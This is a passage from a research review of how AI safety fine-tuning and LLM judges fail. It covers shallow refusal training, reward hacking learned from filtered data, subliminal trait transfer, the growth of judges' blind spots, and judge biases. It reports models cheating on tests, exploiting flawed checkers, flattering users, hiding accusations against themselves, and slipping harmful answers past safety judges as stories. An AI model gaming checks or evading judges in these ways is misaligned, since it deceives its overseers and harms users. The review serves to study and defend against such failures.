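The model lost little general quality. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. The repair also worked, though less completely, against attacks that do not supply a harmful opening directly. Qi and colleagues note that a model would be unlikely to produce such disjointed examples on its own, so drawing more samples is not a practical substitute for writing them.

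Shallow training may also be easy to undo. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, with the largest changes at the start of the answers. Even fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising dialogues, raised the rate to 23.4%. Penalising changes to the token probabilities, most strongly over the first five tokens, kept the rate at 4.6% after the harmful examples and 3.2% after the summaries, with almost no loss of summarising skill.

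These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, but researchers still describe safety training as shallow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to models' tendency to stay consistent with the text they have already written. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged version of DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper reports that the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models. Both versions train on the rejected answers, which filtering discards.

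*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request before deciding whether to answer. In this model, safety training has its largest effect around the decision and smaller effects throughout the assessment. This pattern somewhat resembles the reasoned answers in Kutasov and colleagues' steered data, but they did not measure where in a transcript their training had its effect.

#### Recognising harm without acting on it

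A model that continues a harmful answer may still have internal signs that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then examined the model's internal state at that point. The signs of harm were clearer the further the harmful answer had gone, and much clearer at the inserted marker than at the answer's own tokens.

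Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a similar gap in models that reason before answering. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. In several poorly protected models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, while well-protected models showed little or no drop. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, cut the attack success rate to below 10%. This suggests that the models had detected the harm but did not refuse.

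Yin and colleagues then used the size of the drop to choose training examples. Training on 1.7% of the original safety data improved safety about as much as training on the full set. A filter based only on the finished answer cannot identify these cases, because the model can produce an acceptable answer whether its refusal holds steady or nearly collapses.

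## What passes a filter that makes no mistakes

Fine-tuning reinforces an entire accepted answer, including its reasoning. A judge that checks only the conclusion can therefore be right every time and still accept reasoning that produces bad behaviour on other problems.

### Honest solutions that increased cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) produced this effect on purpose in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with several test cases, one of them wrong. In one problem, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so the only way to pass every test is to write special code for that input, which the researchers counted as cheating.

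The researchers sampled answers with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and 28% of the answers were cheats. They drew ten answers to each problem, kept one that a language-model judge classified as honest, and filtered the resulting set again. They then searched by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 solutions.

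They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on this set. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before. When they left the system prompt in place during training, cheating fell.

Cheats that slipped through the filter probably don't explain the effect, because it also appeared in a multiple-choice version. In that version, the model reasoned about the problem and then picked either an honest program or a special-cased one, so nobody needed a judge to tell them apart.

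The reasoning in the 146 solutions is a more likely cause. In half of the solutions the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one of them was wrong. On the smallest-number problem, the model noticed the error, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote the correct program. But of ten solutions picked at random, the researchers considered seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

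### How correct verdicts can make a model worse

Some made-up figures show how this could happen. Suppose the model cheats only when its reasoning includes a plan to pass the tests, and then only 40% of the time. With the system prompt, 70% of its answers include such a plan, so it cheats on 28% of them. The filter removes the answers that cheat, but 42 of every 72 that remain, or 58%, still include the plan. Without the system prompt, the untrained model makes such a plan only 5% of the time and cheats 2% of the time.

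Training on the accepted answers without the system prompt pushes the frequency of planning from 5% towards 58%. None of these answers contain cheating, even after planning, so a model that fit them perfectly would never cheat. But suppose the model learns to plan 58% of the time, while its rate of cheating after a plan falls only from 40% to 10%. It then cheats 5.8% of the time, nearly three times as often as before. Cheating would fall overall only if the rate after a plan dropped below 3.4%.

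Under these assumptions, the same training would reduce cheating from 36% to 5.8% in a model that already planned to pass the tests 90% of the time. Azarbal and colleagues found a similar split when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often before the training. In every model, training without the system prompt left more cheating than training with it.

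If a habit appears in a share $q$ of the samples and the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of those samples, the habit's share of the accepted samples is $qa/A$, where $A$ is the overall acceptance rate. In the example, the system prompt made planning 14 times as common, and the filter then cut its share by only a sixth. The formula also applies when developers don't alter the prompt, so a bad habit becomes more common whenever the samples that contain it pass more often than average.

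The experiment lacks one important control: a model trained on the programs alone, with the reasoning removed. If cheating had still risen in that model, the cause would have to be something in the programs themselves. The results on other models suggest that the visible reasoning matters, but the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the solutions, so a signal specific to that model may have contributed.

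Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only on this coding task and its multiple-choice version. They think it is almost certainly not the reason frontier models cheat today. Their result shows that cheating can increase even when the filter judges every outcome correctly, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Judging the reasons as well

Developers could have the judge assess the reasoning too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which a model explained decisions by citing the features that determined them, and the researchers could score each explanation exactly. Training on this score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87 on new cases. When the reward depended only on the outcome, 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal, and the score fell to 0.71.

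Judging reasons is also harder than judging outcomes. One of the flawed judges in that experiment checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite eight features when three were enough, since a longer list is more likely to pass that check.

A filter for stated intentions has a different weakness. It cannot distinguish an answer written without the intention from one written with the intention but not stating it. Research on subliminal learning suggests that training on the second kind of answer could still do harm.

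### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in April 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text. They called this subliminal learning. They gave a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through a system prompt or fine-tuning. This "teacher" then wrote unrelated data, often lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They fine-tuned a "student", which started as a copy of the original model, on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before.

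The effect extends beyond harmless preferences. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers also produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. But most of the traits studied were simple, and Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider it unclear how more complex traits might pass between models.

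van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and added new traits. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists of numbers, of which 10,000 went into training. For comparison, a control student trained on numbers from the same model without the system prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-favouring teacher did so in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In Qwen, a few animals even became less popular after training on numbers from a teacher that loved them.

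A judge would struggle to find the signal in such data. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal may sometimes be simple, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies. The random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

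### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student have the same starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about (summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*).

The idea follows from the earlier result that a model's own unfiltered samples carry no signal on average. Let the student have parameters $\theta$ and the teacher $\theta + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the teacher's change and $\varepsilon$ is small. Write $g(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. The teacher gives $y$ a probability of about $p_\theta(y \mid x)\,(1 + \varepsilon\,\Delta \cdot g(y))$, so the average gradient over its samples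 is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,g(y) + \varepsilon \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big(\Delta \cdot g(y)\big)\,g(y).$$

The first sum is zero. The dot product of the second with $\Delta$ is $\varepsilon$ times the average of $(\Delta \cdot g(y))^2$, which cannot be negative. So on average, training on the teacher's samples never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer.

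Compared with training on the student's own accepted answers, training on the teacher's accepted answers adds a pull towards the teacher proportional to the variance of $\Delta \cdot g(y)$ among those answers. The pull disappears only if the teacher and student would give the accepted answers in the same proportions. A judge can be right about which answers are acceptable every time without making those proportions match.

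The calculation shows only that the student moves slightly closer to the teacher's parameters, which doesn't guarantee that the trait will show up in the student's behaviour. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work which found that a system prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. Other work it cites found that most of the signal is at a few tokens where teachers with different traits would predict different continuations.

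What exactly the student learns is also unclear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most studies can't distinguish a student that loves owls from one in which the concept of an owl has merely become more active. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait similar to the teacher's sometimes grows more in the student than the teacher's own trait does, so a test for one suspected trait could miss the change.

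### How much the shared weights matter

In early experiments, the effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student named tigers 8.4% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored tigers, and 2.6% of the time after.

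Tang and colleagues tested the condition more finely with versions of Pythia that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
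| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The models therefore don't need to share weights for some transfer to occur, but the effect is far stronger within a single model.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on training only a small set of added parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they updated all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained with its default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they updated all the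 parameters of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Full fine-tuning may weaken the effect in some models, but developers can't rely on full fine-tuning as a safeguard.

### When self-distillation carries a hidden trait

Rejection-sampled self-distillation fully meets the shared-weights condition, because the same model is both teacher and student. But if the model is unchanged and samples under the same prompt the developers use in training, there is no trait difference to pass on. In that case, $\varepsilon$ in the calculation above is zero, and all the expected signal comes from the judge. The model keeps the traits it had, and the filter may strengthen any that help answers pass.

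The risk arises when the model that writes the samples differs from the model that learns from them, even if only in its prompt. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to this case in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They used a system prompt to give a model a favourite animal and had it write solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They removed solutions that had wrong answers or mentioned the animal, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest without the system prompt. This is rejection-sampled self-distillation with a changed prompt and a reliable answer checker.

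The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability that the model names the animal, averaged over training and over several animals. The last column shows the results with an added penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Model | Samples without the animal prompt | Samples with the animal prompt | Same samples, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.1 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
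| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | +13.3 | +4.1 |

Only Gemma changed much, and the results for the two larger Qwen models could be due to chance. The filter removed only explicit mentions of the animal, so subtler hints may have remained. Still, the Gemma result shows that training can pass on something unrelated to mathematics even when the checker accepts only correct solutions.

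Safety developers who use a steering instruction want the trained model to pick up a trait from the samples, but the instruction may change more than they intend. A model told that a request is harmful might also become curt or suspicious, and those traits could spread to harmless conversations without appearing in any single refusal. Lee and colleagues checked their ThinkSafe models for needless refusals and lost reasoning ability, which would reveal only some of these side effects.

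A different checkpoint of the same model can also create the gap. STaR, ReST-EM and *STAR-S* all sample from the latest model but restart fine-tuning from the base model. The latest model is then a teacher that shares its starting weights with the student, which is the situation the theorem describes. If an earlier round taught the teacher a bad habit, its accepted answers could pass some of that habit to the restarted model, so restarting may not discard all the unwanted changes from earlier rounds. The same could happen when developers train a model with reinforcement learning, filter its samples for correctness, and use them to train an earlier checkpoint. None of the experiments described here tested this for a safety-relevant habit.

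The judge may be another source. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train small models on lists of numbers or invented syllables that the models themselves generated. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, and it influenced the student only through its scores. In 17 of the 46 usable combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair, the student's preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, about a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges built on a different model family.

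They did not test filtering. A yes/no judge that is always right treats all acceptable answers alike, so it cannot pass on a preference among them. Best-of-$N$ selection can, because the scores determine which of several acceptable answers the model trains on.

### Preventing or reversing the transfer

The penalty in Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiment is a KL term that is strongest in the first pass over the data and then fades to zero. Averaged over the five models, it cut the rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the gain in mathematics accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. The effect on accuracy varied by model, and Llama 3's gain fell by 7.3 points. The penalty worked better when applied early than late, and it was more reliable than rephrasing the prompts in the training data.

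Developers who don't know which trait to look for can try Egan and colleagues' method. One teacher model generates several datasets on different tasks, and the developers fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each. The skills needed vary from task to task, but a trait of the teacher should change every copy in much the same way. The developers then find the most consistent direction of change across the copies, which they can exaggerate to see its effect and then remove. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the method recovered the hidden animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. It always returns some direction, so people still have to work out whether that direction represents a trait.

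When a known prompt causes the trait, the simplest precaution is to leave that prompt in the training examples. Egan and colleagues describe this method, called inoculation prompting, as a way to prevent subliminal learning. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to the prompt, which makes it less likely to show the behaviour when the prompt is absent. Cheating also fell in Azarbal and colleagues' comparison run, which kept the system prompt that encouraged it.

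Developers can also use a mismatch between prompts to improve behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they trained on well-behaved answers to prompts that called for ruthlessness. Steering instructions for safety rely on a similar mismatch. In Azarbal and colleagues' main experiment, the mismatch was reversed. The training prompt was more innocent than the sampling prompt, so the model learned to think about cheating even when the prompt didn't suggest it.

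## How the judge's mistakes are learned and repeated

Real judges make mistakes in both directions. When a judge rejects a good answer, the developers lose a training example, and when it accepts a bad one (a false accept), they gain a bad example. Suppose 45% of a model's answers to a request are good, 50% are harmful in ways the judge always catches, and 5% are harmful in a way it always misses. The judge accepts half of the answers. If fine-tuning fits the accepted answers perfectly, one round has this effect:

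| | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 45% | 90% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 50% | 0% |
| Harmful answers the judge misses | 5% | 10% |
| Harm according to the judge | 50% | 0% |

The training cut the share of harmful answers from 55% to 10%, so it was still worth doing. But the judge detects none of the remaining harmful answers, and the share it misses has doubled. If the developers also use this judge to block harmful answers in the released product, users will receive harmful answers to 10% of these requests, up from 5% before the training.

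A judge's blind spot is the share of a model's bad answers that the judge accepts. Here it was 5 in 55, or 9%, before training and 100% afterwards, although the judge did not change. Measuring the blind spot on the starting model can therefore greatly underestimate it for the trained model.

If the judge is consistent and the fit is perfect, missed harm grows by a factor of $1/A$ in the first round and does not grow after that. An imperfect fit would spread the growth over several rounds.

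People can't detect this problem from the judge's own figures, but they can find it by reading a random sample of the accepted answers. If 10% of those answers are harmful, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. If only one in a thousand is harmful, reviewers need to read about 3,000 for a similar chance.

### Small preferences add up

A judge can also do damage without accepting a harmful answer. Suppose it accepts blanket refusals 99% of the time and careful, partly helpful answers 80% of the time, and the starting model gives one refusal for every six careful answers. Under the formula for repeated rounds given earlier, each round multiplies the ratio of refusals to careful answers by $0.99/0.80$, or about 1.24.

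| Rounds | Refusals per careful answer | Refusals as a share of answers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 14% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 17% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 33% | 86% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 58% | 91% |

After ten rounds, refusals are 1.4 times as common as careful answers. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so the developers would think the model was steadily improving while it became less useful.

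A much worse judge might reject half of the careful answers and half of the refusals at random. This discards half of the samples, but the ratio between the two stays at one to six however many rounds the developers run. Training increases the share of the answers that the judge accepts more often than others, and an average error rate doesn't show which answers those are.

The table is based on a judge that gives a new, partly random verdict each time. If the judge always rejected the same fifth of the careful answers, the ratio would rise to 0.21 in the first round and stay there.

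Judges seem to favour the style of a refusal. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models to compare an answer with a copy that opened with an apology and was otherwise identical. The right verdict was always a tie, but nine of the models clearly preferred the apologetic copy. For GPT-4 Turbo, the copy's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. The effect was much smaller when the two answers came from different models. In that test, adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by at most 15 points. These tests show a preference for apologetic wording, which isn't quite the same as preferring blanket refusals to careful help. A judge's agreement with human raters did not predict whether it favoured the apology, so checking that agreement, the usual way to validate a judge, can miss this bias.

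### Random errors and consistent ones

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how different kinds of judging error affect training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a version of GRPO on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, training raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added specific faults to the checker and tracked true accuracy separately.

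| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers that use a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stalls below its potential |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below its potential |
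| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to nearly zero |

The models found ways to avoid the consistent false rejects. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model used them in different kinds of answers. It put "Certainly" at the start of an answer and then usually did the sum correctly. When it used "python", it wrote something resembling a program and made up the output, giving about −33.05 for the sum above instead of 79.637. In further tests with three-token phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how common the phrase was initially and on whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than average.

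The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the training results. In one comparison, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

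#### What changes when rejected answers are dropped

Random false rejects should do even less harm in filtered fine-tuning than in GRPO, because filtered fine-tuning doesn't penalise rejected answers. They would reduce the number of examples without changing the mix. A consistent fault like the ban on English could be worse for filtered fine-tuning if answers are sampled only once, because almost none would pass at first and the model would have little chance to adapt.

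The contrast between random and consistent false accepts carries over directly. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and two judges each accept all of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones. One picks the fifth at random each time, and the other always accepts the same wrong answers. With a perfect fit, the model's accuracy would be as follows:

| Judge's false accepts | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
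|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 56% | 86% | 97% |
| Always the same answers | 20% | 56% | 56% | 56% |

The judges have the same error rate and produce the same results in the first round. In later rounds, random mistakes average out, but consistent ones permanently stop progress. GRPO stalls similarly once every answer in a group earns the reward.

Collapse is a harder case. If the judge accepts every right answer, fitting the accepted answers perfectly can never lower accuracy, because each right answer's probability is multiplied by $1/A$. But a habit of writing code is easier for a model to learn than accurate arithmetic. Suppose a model writes code in 10% of its answers and is right in 5% of those, compared with 30% of the others. The judge accepts all right answers and all answers that contain code. Suppose also that training makes the model write code as often as the accepted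 answers do, but doesn't improve its arithmetic.

| Rounds | Answers with code | Acceptance rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 37% | 28% |
| 1 | 27% | 49% | 23% |
| 2 | 55% | 69% | 16% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% | 10% |
| 4 | 93% | 95% | 7% |

Dropping the rejected answers does not protect against collapse, at least in a model that learns the judge's weakness faster than it learns the task. Egashira and colleagues did not test filtered fine-tuning, and how often collapse would happen with that method is unknown.

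They did test a remedy, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker in one step out of ten largely repaired the stalled runs. In the collapsing run, this only slowed the decline, and preventing it required using the perfect checker every second step. With 256 answers per step over 500 steps, even the lighter schedule requires 12,800 correct verdicts, which would be a lot of transcripts for people to read.

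### Selecting too hard on a flawed score

Best-of-$N$ selection has a related problem, which researchers call over-optimisation. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They let one reward model stand in for human opinion, trained other reward models on its labels, and selected answers using those imperfect copies. For best-of-$N$, the true reward followed the curve

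$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the imperfect reward model and its training data. The true reward rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, even though the score used for selection keeps improving. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

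A single round of best-of-5 leaves little room for this, since it moves the target by at most 0.81 nats. Repeated rounds are more dangerous because they can turn a mild selection rule into an extreme one. If each of five answers is already the best of five, the best among them is the best of 25. With a perfect fit and a fixed, finely graded score, fifteen rounds would amount to picking the best of $5^{15}$ answers, or about 30 billion. Real training falls far short of that.

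This is a reason to run fewer rounds, and so is the human raters' preference for ReST's single-round version. But the number of rounds matters less if the judge also improves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which over-optimisation shrank over successive iterations as the reward models came closer to the true standard. The gains levelled off after about three iterations. Restarting from the base model each time was the most reliable choice, but it limited how far the model could improve.

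A poor scoring method can also mislead from the start. Filtering Claude's honeypot transcripts with Anthropic's preference model worked less well than using a simple check for misbehaviour.

#### When the lesson spreads

So far, the judge's mistakes have affected only the kinds of answer it misjudges. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a 2024 post, tested whether training on misjudged answers also changes behaviour on other tasks. It used expert iteration, a form of rejection-sampled self-distillation. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a hidden scratchpad for reasoning and four sets of tasks with flawed scoring rules, which rewarded behaviour such as telling users what they wanted to hear. In each of 15 rounds, they took 100 prompts from each set, sampled five answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one.

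On four other sets of tasks, the trained model exploited flawed scoring 2.6 times as often as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point, on a task where an email assistant can hide an accusation against itself, to 19 points, on a task where the model can choose code that merely passes faulty tests. In its scratchpads, the trained model reasoned more often about what its conversation partner believed and how someone would evaluate its answer. This may explain the increase, since such reasoning helps with gaming many different tests.

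This is the most direct evidence that filtering with a bad judge can teach a general habit, but it comes from one older model, multiple-choice tasks, and training prompts that all rewarded the wrong behaviour. A safety judge that errs on a few answers in a hundred would reinforce the wrong behaviour much more weakly. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* summarises related work in which fine-tuning on demonstrations of harmless reward hacking also led models to new kinds of reward hacking, though those models were not learning from their own filtered answers.

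### Better models can be harder to judge

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how often a judge accepted wrong solutions. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes solved GSM8K problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judge accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The acceptance rate levelled off among the three largest models, with differences within the margin of error.

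Rajput and colleagues think stronger models make subtler mistakes. This may be partly because stronger models fail only on harder problems, which the judge may be unable to solve. Either way, developers can't assume that a judge will keep missing the same kinds of mistakes as the model improves.

Stronger judges miss far fewer errors but reject more correct answers. On difficult problems from MATH, GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini missed 5% to 9%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the solutions when only 39% were wrong, which means it rejected roughly one in seven of the correct ones. Rajput and colleagues studied systems that send every rejected answer to an expensive model, so each false reject cost money. In rejection-sampled self-distillation, a false reject only means drawing another sample, provided the judge doesn't reject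 one kind of good answer more than another. A strict, capable judge is therefore better suited to filtering than to the systems they studied.

They also ran a training loop with a 7-billion-parameter model. The judge's estimate of the error rate in answers delivered to users stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The true rate rose because the training damaged the model, but the judge's figures did not show this.

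That loop trained the model on a teacher's corrections of its rejected answers, so it wasn't self-distillation. There was also only one training run, so exactly how the true error rate changed during training means little. The size of the gap is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on how the model was trained, because any measurement that relies on the judge leaves out the errors the judge misses.

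Missed errors should become more common in a self-distillation loop, but not in a loop where a teacher corrects the rejected answers. In the earlier example, 5% of answers were harmful and always accepted. If developers replaced the rejected half with a teacher's good answers, the missed harm would stay at 5%. Self-distillation replaces the rejected half with more of what the judge accepted, including the missed harm, so the share rises to 10%. Rajput and colleagues simulated a similar comparison on a simple classification task with a very large blind spot. Users received wrong answers 33% of the time with no training, 25% after training on the teacher's corrections alone, and 30% when the training data also included the model's own accepted answers.

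### How much harm safety judges miss

Researchers have to measure safety judges' blind spots against human labels. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. A language model then rewrote the answers as stories while keeping the content, and a human annotator confirmed that the labels still applied.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories |
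|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |

A single answer accounts for two points, so the small differences are not meaningful. The larger ones matter for training because the filter would favour harmful answers written in one style over those written in another. If a model wrote half of its harmful answers as stories and half in the original style, three quarters of those that got past the HarmBench classifier would be stories. Rewriting the answers as bullet points hardly changed any judge's accuracy.

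Even the lowest of these miss rates can spoil the data on difficult prompts. Suppose a judge accepts every safe answer and misses 2% of harmful ones. The share of harmful answers among those it accepts depends on how often the model answers safely:

| Safe answers from the model | Harmful share of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

Drawing hundreds of samples in search of a rare safe answer will therefore mostly turn up unsafe answers that the judge mistakenly accepts. A steering instruction makes safe answers common, which saves samples and keeps the judge's mistakes to a small share of the training data.

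A newer test found that many judges are now hard to mislead by style alone. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed sentences to 600 answers, changing how they sounded but leaving the original text intact. Most of the eight judges barely changed their verdicts. A few had specific weaknesses, and in the worst case one general-purpose model reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts. An easy change to the grading prompt, telling the model to ignore tone and assess only the harmful content, reduced this to 1.7%, but developers have to know which weakness to look for.

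Asking a judge several times did much less to correct its mistakes. With the original grading prompt, this model made the same mistake on all three attempts for 14.4% of the answers. With the added sentence that caused the most errors, a safety classifier in the same study was wrong on 12.3% of the answers, and wrong all three times on 11.9%. OpenAI's practice of keeping the lowest of several scores removes random noise, but it can't remove errors that the judge repeats on every attempt.

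*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test four safety judges on answers obtained through jailbreaks. On a balanced selection of these answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing on average, and their accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answers. The researchers had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and people considered just 1,437 of them harmful. The collection therefore contains many difficult cases and is better for measuring false alarms than missed harm. The variation between models is still a concern for repeated training, because each round produces a new model for the old judge to assess.

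### Models that judge their own answers

A model that judges its own answers may miss the same mistakes it makes when writing them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models on criteria that a program can check, such as a unit test for code or an instruction to use no commas. They measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as passed. On the coding tests, most judges made this mistake more often with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass a failure of its own as one by an unrelated model. On the instruction-following test, the differences were much smaller, and only two were statistically clear.

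Some of this apparent favouritism may come from the difficulty of the questions. A model tends to fail on questions it finds hard, and it may judge any answer to those questions badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies and compared each judge's support for its own worse answers with its support for equally bad answers from other models. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On one test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5 7B's support for its own worse answers was 37.6%, only 4.9 points higher than its support for the other models' answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figure was 43.5%, which was 22.9 points higher. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias they found persists when they control for difficulty, so the two studies disagree mainly about how large it is.

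A model may accept its own bad answers because it favours its own output or because it misjudges hard questions. Self-distillation trains the model on those answers in either case, so the damage is much the same, but the remedies differ. Using a different judge of the same ability should remove the favouritism, while reducing errors on hard questions requires a more capable judge.

How developers present the answer also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and then rate it, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the code appeared in the user's message. In a new conversation, the models almost always rated working code above broken code, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the model wrote and rated the code in a single response, the score fell to 0.89, mostly because it rated broken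 code higher. Just telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. Developers who use a model as its own judge should therefore at least start a new conversation to get its rating. They should also test the judge on answers it has just written. The bias was weak or absent on text from other sources, so tests on such text make the judge look better than it is.

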